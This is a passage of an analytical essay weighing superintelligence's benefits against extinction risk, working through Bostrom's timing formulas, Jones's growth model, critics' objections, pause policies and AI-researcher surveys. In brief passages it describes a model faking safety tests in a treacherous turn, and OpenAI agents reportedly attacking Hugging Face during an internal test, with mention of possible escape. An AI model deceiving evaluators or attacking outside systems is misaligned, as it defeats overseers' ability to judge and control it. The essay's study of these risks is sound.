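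Amodei is much less hopeful about peace than about health. He sees "no strong reason" to expect AI to favor peace or democracy, because it can help both sides in a conflict and could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance. He proposes that democracies secure a lead in AI and offer to share the benefits with countries that support them. If that worked, it might deter war, but a rival that expected to fall permanently behind would have a reason to race or even attack first.

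In a pandemic, a superintelligence could identify a new virus and design a vaccine within days. Factories would still have to make billions of doses, and health workers would have to deliver them, while an attacker needs to release a virus only once. Defenses that work against any virus, such as better air filtering, would help to reduce the attacker's advantage because people could install them before an outbreak.

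The same intelligence could create new dangers. Bostrom and colleagues warn that it might discover a weapon that could destroy humanity and that almost anyone could build. Controlling such a weapon might require surveillance and international cooperation on an unprecedented scale. Bostrom adds that the world could become more dangerous before superintelligence arrives, if weaker systems set off a major war or spread the ability to make biological weapons.

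### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom's 2014 book distinguishes two kinds of risk, which helps in comparing the dangers a superintelligence might remove with the danger of creating one. A "state risk" accumulates for as long as a condition lasts. For example, humanity runs a small risk of a huge asteroid impact every year it lacks a defense. A "step risk" arises once, in passing from one condition to another. Creating a superintelligence is a step risk, so spreading the transition over more years doesn't in itself add to the danger.

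Suppose that the risk of an existential catastrophe from everything except AI is 0.1% a year. The chance of at least one such catastrophe in a century is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

A superintelligence that removed this risk at once would lower the total risk over the century only if the transition itself carried a risk below 9.5%.

The threshold falls if the superintelligence removes only part of the yearly risk or adds new dangers. If r is the yearly risk without it and s is the yearly risk afterwards, the transition risk has to be below

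1 − ((1 − r)/(1 − s))¹⁰⁰.

| Effect on a yearly risk of 0.1% | Yearly risk afterwards | Transition risk must be below |
|---|---|---|
| Removes all of it | 0 | 9.5% |
| Removes 90% | 0.01% | 8.6% |
| Removes half | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| Removes half and adds 0.03% | 0.08% | 2.0% |
| Removes half and adds 0.05% | 0.10% | No level is low enough |

In the last row, even a perfectly safe transition would leave the total risk unchanged. The new weapons that worry Bostrom and colleagues therefore matter a lot to the calculation, because a small yearly risk can cancel most of the benefit.

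Nobody knows the true yearly risk, but 0.1% is plausible. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI add up to about 9% over the next century, or roughly 0.1% a year, mostly from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers. He put the risk from AI at 10%, about the same as the other risks combined. These estimates are one careful person's guesses.

The result also depends on the period considered. Over a thousand years, a yearly risk of 0.1% compounds to 63%. That would justify a very dangerous transition if people had no other way to lower the risk, but with that much time they probably would have one.

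In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argues that if people are going to build both superintelligence and another dangerous technology, such as advanced nanotechnology, they should build superintelligence first. It could then protect them from the other technology, whereas in the reverse order they would have to survive both dangers without help. The argument assumes that superintelligence is coming anyway, and it doesn't account for what people might learn about alignment in the meantime.

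A model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom summarizes, takes that learning into account. Waiting lowers humanity's total risk as long as each year of safety work raises the chance of surviving the transition by a larger proportion than the yearly state risk. With a current chance of 80% and a state risk of 0.1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if it raises the chance by more than about 0.08 percentage points. By this measure, even slow progress on safety would justify a long delay. But the measure includes only humanity's survival, not the deaths from ordinary diseases during the wait.

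## How should the possible catastrophe be weighed against the possible benefits?

The answer depends mostly on whose lives count. Someone who counts only people alive today has a reason to accept a large risk, because nearly all of those people will be dead within a century anyway. Counting future generations too gives a reason to wait much longer, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a few decades of delay would make little difference to them.

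Philosophers distinguish between person-affecting and impersonal views of whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts only people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses, while an impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on those choices. Bostrom argued mainly from the impersonal view for two decades. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he works out what follows from the person-affecting view, and the results are much more favorable to building superintelligence soon.

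Opponents often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the analogy of bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient tomorrow, but without it the disease will probably do so within months. Likewise, without superintelligence, about 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and aging. But a surgeon, unlike a developer of superintelligence, normally needs the patient's consent.

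### Launch now or never

Bostrom first compares launching a superintelligence immediately with never launching one. He estimates that the average person would live 40 more years without it, since world life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If it is launched, he supposes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. At that constant risk, a person would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007).

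If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, perhaps because aging proved too hard to stop, the threshold would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

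The general condition also allows for changes in the quality of life:

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the values of a year of life before and after. A constant death rate is one divided by life expectancy, so m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If people gained only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

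In a reply to a forum critic, Bostrom warned that it would "risk being highly misleading" to call a 97% risk acceptable. The calculation shows only that life expectancy would rise. It doesn't account for who gets the extra years, and it counts a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as one of 40. The warning is important because the tables of thresholds in his paper are titled "Acceptable AI-risk", which encourages this misreading.

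The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the new medicine. If only 1% of people got 1,400 years and the rest still got 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the threshold would be about 25%. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires got it, as one commenter suggested, average life expectancy would rise by a little over four hours.

### How long should people wait?

A third choice is to launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to lower the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. The appendix to Bostrom's paper assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls exponentially at a rate k, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−kt). The life expectancy of people alive today is then highest if the launch comes after

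t = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

years. If the formula gives a negative number, the best time is now. Rearranging it shows that the best moment comes when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k).

Comparing the gain and loss from one more year of waiting shows why. Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by about a tenth of its value each year. Another year lowers it by about 5 percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, and they would have had a 50% chance of surviving the launch, so the loss is only 1.25 points and it's worth waiting. As the risk falls, each year of safety work removes less of it, while each death is a greater loss because the person would have had a better chance of surviving. At a risk of about 19%, the gain and loss are equal.

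With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and k = 0.1, a starting risk of 50% reaches that level after about 9.5 years.

| Wait in years | Risk at launch | People alive today who live to see it | Average years of life from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| 5 | 30% | 88% | 866 |
| 9.5 | 19% | 79% | 899 |
| 20 | 7% | 61% | 807 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 47% | 666 |

Bostrom's table of waiting times measures progress as the percentage by which the risk falls each year. A 10% yearly fall corresponds to k = 0.105, which shortens the best wait in this example slightly, to 9.4 years. For a starting risk of 20%, the formula and the table both give 8 months. A commenter who recreated the table found one error. For a starting risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year, the table lists a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

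The best wait before launch can be longer when safety improves at a moderate rate than when it improves very slowly or very quickly. With a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if the risk falls by only 1% a year, because too many people would die before waiting made much difference. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about nine years. If it halves every year, the best wait is about four years, because most of the safety work is finished sooner.

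The table also shows that changing the launch date has a fairly small effect on life expectancy. Launching after five years instead of 9.5 lowers it by only about 4%, and waiting 20 years lowers it by about 10%. So even a modest reason outside the model, such as some concern for future generations, can move the best date by a decade.

The model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It assumes that 2.5% of the people alive today die each year, because that gives them an average of 40 more years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive today will die decades from now. At a death rate of 0.75%, the best moment in the example would come after 21 years, at a risk of about 6%. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they get older, so on Bostrom's other assumptions the best wait is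 between 9.5 and 21 years.

The result also depends on how long people would live afterwards. If they gained only 20 years of life, the best time to wait in the example would be about 20 years, even at Bostrom's death rate. His case for launching soon therefore depends largely on what superintelligence could do about aging, the benefit with the least evidence.

### Impatience, risk aversion and age

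Many people care less about the distant future than about the next few years, which economists represent with a discount rate. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. Discounting makes most of the 1,400 years count for almost nothing, so the best launch date moves later. But if life after the launch is much better, discounting can also move the date earlier, because people want the better life to start sooner.

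Risk aversion is another reason for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Bostrom accounts for this by letting the value of a lifespan grow more slowly than its length. At the medium level of risk aversion he takes from health economics, doubling a lifespan makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is a bad bet.

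Putting the example with a 50% starting risk through his formulas gives these results:

| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | 9.5 years | 19% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | 11.6 years | 16% |
| The same, and life becomes twice as good | 6.7 years | 26% |
| The same, with medium risk aversion | 8.5 years | 21% |

None of these changes makes much difference, and Bostrom finds the same for most of the cases he considers. But all four rows share the assumptions that matter most, including that a successful launch gives everyone 1,400 years of life and that safety work steadily lowers the risk. The second assumption is doubtful because in 2026 OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-6 Astra did worse than Astra in safety tests.

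The average hides a conflict between people of different ages. In the example, someone with ten years left to live would want the launch almost immediately, at a risk of nearly 50%. A child with 70 years left would do better to wait 14 years, until the risk had fallen to 12%. People who are poor or in pain also have less to lose, so Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier date.

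Bostrom rejects the opposite view, that a person who has lived for about 70 years has had a full life and gains little from more. On that view, the young have the stronger claim and the launch should come later. He argues that extra years seem worth little in old age mainly because old people are often ill and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

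Older people may also care more about their grandchildren's survival than about their own. Bostrom replies that younger people care about their parents and grandparents too, so the two kinds of concern might roughly cancel out. But they don't cancel out if grandparents would give up far more for their grandchildren than their grandchildren would for them, which seems likely.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

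In the example so far, safety research advances at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks this research will advance fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, slower progress for several years, and then very little.

The rule from the previous example shows how this affects the best launch date. Suppose that AGI arrives with a 20% risk of catastrophe and that researchers can halve this in the first six months. While progress is that fast, it's worth waiting until the risk falls below 2%. After six months the risk is 10%. If researchers can then cut the remaining risk by only 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above 19%, so the best choice is to launch as soon as the six months of rapid progress end.

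In Bostrom's richer version, which includes discounting and risk aversion, the best pause is often a few months or a few years. He also finds that hurrying to AGI can be worthwhile, because a year of safety work does more good once the system exists. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The pause would also give researchers time to test the system. Bostrom models this with an AGI whose risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk. Ignoring any safety work done before the test, a single pass lowers the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, while a single failure raises it to about 80%. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance.

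Real tests might be worse than Bostrom's simulated ones, which he calls infrequent and insensitive but which still catch the worst systems almost every time. A real system planning a treacherous turn would try to pass, and a very capable one might pass every time. A pass would then provide almost no evidence about the systems that people have most reason to fear.

A late pause also protects people only if the danger starts with the public launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test inside OpenAI, before the model most responsible had been released. If a superintelligence could escape in the same way, hurrying to build one and then studying it would be more dangerous than the harbor image suggests. But the incident supports Bostrom in one respect, because investigators learned things from the agents' records that they could hardly have learned from weaker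 systems.

Conditions outside the laboratory could also change the best length of a pause. New weapons or wars brought on by weaker AI would favor a shorter pause, while effective anti-aging drugs would favor a longer one. Suppose people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years does now.

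One commenter objected that Bostrom treats such drugs as a side case without estimating how likely they are. If ordinary medicine gave people 200 more years on average, the best wait in the example with a 50% starting risk would rise from 9.5 years to about 25. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but says it has been slow so far. He also thinks there is a decent chance that people can already preserve bodies well enough for later revival, though hardly anyone signs up for it.

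### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a person who wants to maximize the number of good lives should put safety far ahead of speed. He estimated that the stars in our supercluster of galaxies could support about 10²³ people at a time, so every year of delay in reaching them prevents an enormous number of lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, and a delay of decades loses only a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. If civilization could last a billion years, one percentage point of extinction risk would be as bad as 10 million years of delay.

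Waiting forever isn't the best choice on the impersonal view, because humanity could die out from other causes in the meantime. Suppose again that the yearly risk of extinction from everything except AI is 0.1%, and that a successful launch would end that risk. If the risk from AI falls at k = 0.1, the best time to launch by Binder's rule is when the AI risk reaches about 1%.

| Starting risk from AI | Best wait, counting people alive today | Best wait, counting humanity's survival |
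|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | About a month |
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 4 months | 30 years |
| 50% | 9.5 years | 39 years |
| 95% | 16 years | 46 years |

The gap is much larger if safety research is slow. With a starting risk of 50% that falls at k = 0.01, the best choice for people alive today is to launch immediately, while the best choice for humanity's survival is to wait about 170 years, by which time hardly anyone alive today would still be living.

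Many people hold some mixture of the two views. A commenter on Bostrom's forum post calculated what would happen if people gave up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch rises from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. So people who are mostly but not entirely selfish might prefer the longer wait, which cuts the danger of extinction by two thirds. This is a strong argument against rushing because it leaves nearly everything else in Bostrom's model unchanged.

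### How much danger is economic growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who also co-wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. He supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year people use it. Jones asks how many years people should use it if they can stop whenever they like and keep what they have gained.

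The answer depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. Jones measures this with a number usually written as γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. When it is 2 or 3, each doubling adds much less than the one before. Jones also assumes that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption today. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and they should stop when a year of life is worth

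growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

times a year's consumption.

| γ | Best number of years | Consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

People who value every doubling of wealth equally (γ = 1) would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. People with γ = 2 would stop before they were twice as rich. A small difference in attitudes to wealth therefore changes the total risk people would accept by a factor of about eight. Economists often use values of γ between 1 and 3, so a good estimate of the danger wouldn't settle the question.

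When γ is 2, the value that wealth can add to life has a ceiling. On Jones's figures, even unlimited consumption would make a year of life only a sixth more valuable than it is today, which would justify a one-time extinction risk of at most 14%. If life expectancy also doubled, the limit would rise to 57%, ignoring discounting. Someone who is already fairly comfortable has much more to gain from a longer life than from a larger income, and Jones likewise finds that people would accept much more danger from an AI that reduced mortality.

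Jones reaches more cautious conclusions than Bostrom in many cases, mostly because he treats getting richer as having limited value, not because he counts the vast populations in *Astronomical Waste*. Bostrom's later models limit the value of extra years of life only mildly, and the benefits he considers include a very large number of those years.

### Objections and Bostrom's replies

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objected to Bostrom's paper on moral grounds. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls its position "abhorrent" and criticizes Bostrom for publishing only the half of the analysis that favors haste. Bostrom says in the paper that he is leaving the impersonal view for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", because Bostrom can always say that he was only exploring an assumption. He worries that politicians and company heads will remember the conclusion without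 the assumption behind it.

Bostrom replied to similar complaints that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct or as his own overall view. He sees it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories are each given some weight, and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. That is a normal way to do philosophy, but the critics have a point about presentation, because the abstract says that developing superintelligence "is" like risky surgery without adding that the comparison leaves out everyone who might be born later.

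Other critics think the paper misrepresents what even the people it counts want. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that people alive today want more than long, pleasant lives for themselves. They may want their children to grow up, humanity to continue, or the world to remain one they understand. A person-affecting view could count these wishes, but Bostrom's model counts only years of life and their quality. Another commenter suggested asking politicians how bad it would be if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Nearly all would call it a catastrophe, but Bostrom's basic model would count no loss.

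Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations, and often leave their successors large debts. A commenter who took his side cited a survey in which people, when asked in the simplest way, didn't rate human extinction as uniquely bad. These are good reasons to doubt that most people hold the impersonal view in its pure form. But people may still care somewhat about what happens after they die, and the 10% calculation shows that even a little concern makes a large difference.

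Another objection is based on a different way to get the same life expectancy. Suppose a government could give 3% of people 1,400 years of life by killing the other 97%. In the simplest model, this is as good as a gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone gets 1,400 years. Most people would find the killing monstrous. But anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the gamble is worse, because the killing would leave survivors who could rebuild.

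Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the first deal produces extremely unequal outcomes. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on moral considerations that the model leaves out, and if those count, consent should too. Häggström thinks developers should have the informed agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they risk everyone's life. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He told critics that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it.

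Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's tables. He expects that most would reject a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He has no survey to support this, and people might change their minds if they were ill or believed that the longer life was really available, so there is reason to ask them.

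Some commenters pointed out that death isn't the worst possible outcome. A superintelligence that obeyed a few powerful people could keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and medicine that prevented death could also prolong suffering. Bostrom's formula can't represent these outcomes, because it gives life after a successful launch a positive value and treats failure as death. As he notes, the formula could also overstate the harm of failure, because a misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive.

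### Which policies follow?

People who disagree about policy often disagree about the numbers as well as about ethics. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a very strict international halt, in which an international authority would monitor any collection of more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 and governments would outlaw research into more powerful AI methods. Bostrom treats them as his main opponents, but someone who accepted their near-certainty of doom would get a long delay from his formula. For people alive today, the best wait is about 35 years if the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, and it is best never to launch if the risk never falls.

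The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, asks for less. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among the first to sign. The safety condition resembles Bostrom's idea of letting evidence decide the launch date, though it sets a much higher standard than his models do. The condition of public support is close to Häggström's demand for consent. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published at about the same time, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. This result fits Häggström's guess better than Bostrom's tables, although the institute campaigns for such limits and one country's answers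 to a short question are not informed consent.

Amodei wants to slow development without stopping it. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes placing outside evaluators in AI companies, then coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and then cooperation between governments, the news agency ANI reported in September 2026. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. Evaluators could supply the evidence that any sensible pause depends on, but they would slow development only if companies acted on their findings. The other two steps would slow development more, but no company can take them alone.

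This was a change of emphasis, since earlier in 2026 Häggström had criticized Amodei for insisting that pushing ahead was the only realistic course. Pacing makes the most sense for someone who thinks the risk is serious but expects safety research to reduce it fairly quickly. Someone who expects little progress from that research would have to choose between accepting the risk and seeking a much longer halt.

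Bostrom is careful to say that his models don't by themselves support any policy, but his conclusion favors speed now and a short pause later. He describes three ways to pause:

- **The leading company uses up its lead.** It delays its launch until a competitor catches up. This needs no new authority and ends by itself, but Bostrom thinks that present leads last only a few months.
- **A government orders a halt.** This could last longer, but might exempt the military or become permanent.
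- **Countries agree on a halt.** Inspectors could check that the largest computing centers were idle. Without tight enforcement, some countries might cheat, while a very strong enforcement system could itself become a danger to freedom.

The six-month pause in the earlier example would use up a six-month lead. A company that wanted the full year or more of fast safety progress would need its rivals to stop too. So a plan that begins with a race to AGI depends on the racers agreeing to stop at the most valuable moment, when each has the strongest reason to continue.

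Bostrom also worries about pausing too soon. If people stop AI development and nothing bad happens, they may refuse to stop again when it matters more. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during a pause, making progress sudden and dangerous once the pause ended. A temporary halt might never end, because the people in charge could keep extending it. These are real dangers, but most are arguments for designing a pause well. A race has comparable dangers, including the chance that nobody manages to stop it.

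Some people oppose slowing AI at all. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing it would lead to preventable deaths, which he called "a form of murder". This is the person-affecting argument with the risk left out. On Bostrom's assumptions, that argument would justify an immediate launch if the risk were below about 19% and falling by a tenth each year, but not if the risk were 50%. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that Donald Trump had also vowed never to "stifle" AI. A government might refuse to slow down because it fears that a rival country will get ahead. That fear is a good reason to reject a halt that binds only one side, but much less of a reason to reject one that both sides can verify.

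## Are catastrophe and salvation the only likely outcomes?

No. A superintelligence that could reshape the world might well make it either wonderful or terrible, but only if nothing restrained it and nobody could correct the result. Otherwise, AI might change the world slowly, as electricity did. It might also leave people comfortable but powerless, weaken the institutions they rely on, or give a few people permanent control. Many AI researchers give some probability to both very good and very bad results, and their answers depend partly on how the question is worded.

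### Why expect an extreme?

The argument that catastrophe and salvation are the only likely outcomes rests on how powerful a superintelligence would be. Budgets, rivals, accidents and other people's refusals limit every human plan, so even a ruthless or very generous government changes the world only partly. A superintelligence would face far fewer obstacles, so the state of the world would come to depend mostly on its goals, and few goals seem to lead to a middling world. A system whose goal was human flourishing could keep removing causes of suffering until hardly any were left, while one indifferent to people could take the land and energy they need to live.

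Several conditions could still produce a mixed outcome. The system's goals might be limited, like those of a program that only schedules trains. Systems with different goals might check one another and bargain. People might keep the ability to correct mistakes. Even an unchecked system might serve one human value and ruin another, for instance by curing every disease but leaving people no choices of their own.

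The physical world could also slow a superintelligence down. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, lists the conditions for a catastrophe within a couple of weeks. Somebody must create a superintelligent system. The system must already have the knowledge it needs or gain it quickly, turn that knowledge into control quickly, have enough knowledge and control to cause a catastrophe, and misuse them immediately.

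Luuk concentrates on the learning, because new physical technology takes experiments. In his simulation, an agent tests hypotheses one at a time. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share r of the hypotheses is useful, the chance of testing a useful one is

β + (1 − β)r.

When r is 10%, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a useful hypothesis 91% of the time and one with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the better agent advances 4.8 times as fast. However rare useful hypotheses become, it can't advance more than nine times as fast (0.9 ÷ 0.1). Slow experiments matter even more. A perfect agent needed about 9 units of time when tests were as quick as software, and 902 when each test took 100 times as long.

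The ceiling of nine depends on the assumption that the weaker agent finds the best hypothesis one time in ten. If people would rarely think of it, their β is close to zero and the possible advantage is very large. A better thinker might also invent a faster test. A slow transformation can end up as extreme as a sudden one, so Luuk's result mainly suggests that people would have more time to react.

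### What AI researchers expect

Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey is now mostly of historical interest, but its four groups of respondents gave very different answers about the long-run outcome of high-level machine intelligence.

| Group | Response rate | Extremely good | Three outcomes in between | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 49% | 17% | 64% | 18% |
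| Conferences on AGI and its risks | 65% | 28% | 49% | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 10% | 31% | 63% | 6% |
| Highly cited AI authors | 29% | 20% | 72% | 8% |

People at the AGI conferences put about half of their probability on the two extremes, while the highly cited authors put only 28% there. The AGI group gave 72 of the 170 responses, so it had a large effect on the overall average. Its members may have understood the subject better, or people who expect AI to change everything may be more likely to attend such conferences.

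AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run larger surveys since 2016. It invites researchers who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. It defines high-level machine intelligence more strictly, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In the first survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of an extremely good long-run outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, such as human extinction.

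*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Of these, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one. AI Impacts concludes that few respondents were confident either way. Someone who gives 20% to paradise and 5% to extinction isn't predicting that the future must be one or the other.

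AI Impacts collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the main figures.

| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median chance of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% |
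| Mean chance of extinction or similar | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance of high-level machine intelligence by | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled while the mean hardly moved. Respondents tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change of opinion can make the median jump. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents in 2024 gave at least 10%, just enough to put the median at 10%.

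The question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects machines to kill everyone and someone who expects people to lose their influence peacefully could therefore give the same answer.

The respondents disagreed about the best pace of AI progress. When AI Impacts asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys asked different questions.

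### How much do the wording and the sample matter?

The wording of a question can shift forecast dates by decades. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year in which high-level machine intelligence would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first group put an even chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. Respondents also expected machines to be able to do every human task by 2047 but every human occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks.

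Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of its questions took the perspective of people who fear extinction, partly because some asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. AI Impacts replies in its methods *FAQ* that four differently worded questions about extinction or something similar got similar answers, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the other. This is a good reply about wording, and the main question about extinction doesn't ask respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists.

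The researchers who answered the survey may be more worried about AI risk than those who didn't. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a forum post about the results, suspected that researchers with little interest in AI risk hadn't opened the survey. Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but within a group, the more worried researchers could still have been more likely to answer. Suppose that in 2024 the 90% who didn't answer were half as likely as the others to put the chance of extinction or similar at 10% or more. Then about 28% of all invited researchers would hold that view, compared with 51% of those who answered.

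An extreme case of self-selection comes from Harvard, where organizers asked the audience of a public event on AI and extinction a similar question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50% before the event, ten times the researchers' 2023 figure.

Hopeful answers vary in the same way. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Only 33% of the practitioners in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) viewed AI's long-term impact favorably.

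AI researchers talk least about extinction when the questions are open-ended. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that a researcher who sorted thousands of their written answers found their worries "far more plural, immediate, and socially-grounded" than stories of extinction suggest. Portfolio, apparently describing the same survey, says that only 3% of more than 4,000 researchers named existential risk as their main concern. This is compatible with a median of 10%, because a person can take an unlikely disaster seriously and still worry more about something else.

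### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge while AI transforms society over decades. As AI takes over routine work, more human jobs would consist of telling it what to do, checking the results and limiting what it can access or change. A company that gave an unreliable system too much freedom would usually suffer the consequences while the stakes were small. Self-driving cars fit this pattern. Cruise had to take its robotaxis off the road in 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept expanding.

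Luuk's simulations give some support to this view. When certain steps needed slow outside approval, the better agent's advantage in digital work fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

But AI companies adopt their own systems first, and they don't have to wait for regulators or cautious customers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any hospital or bank could decide whether to use them. Software also spreads more easily than electric motors did, because customers need only an update rather than a new building.

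Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, are closer to the normal view than to predictions of superintelligence. The panel's median expert expects AI's effects by 2040 to be comparable to those of a "technology of the century", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Portfolio reports that the panel expects generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor will look right if the share stays near that figure and people still approve the important decisions, but wrong if companies hand whole departments over to AI within a year or two and keep doing so after serious failures.

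### A gradual loss of influence

People could also lose control without any AI system attacking them. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) point out that institutions serve people partly because institutions need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and businesses need workers and customers. As machines take over these roles, strikes and boycotts become less effective, and a government can more easily ignore its voters. A milder version of this occurs in countries that depend on oil, because a government funded by oil needs less from its citizens and often gives them less say.

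Each step can look sensible to whoever takes it. A company that leaves decisions to a better AI system outcompetes one that doesn't, and uses its profits to influence the laws that might have restrained it. "We are handing over more and more power to it," David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said of AI in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

One reply is that people don't have to be useful to keep power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote and own property, and governments court them. But they live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to grow old themselves. AI systems that faithfully served their owners could warn them of what was happening, but this wouldn't necessarily stop a race, because each owner might want to keep up even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Norway is a more hopeful example, since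 it was a strong democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

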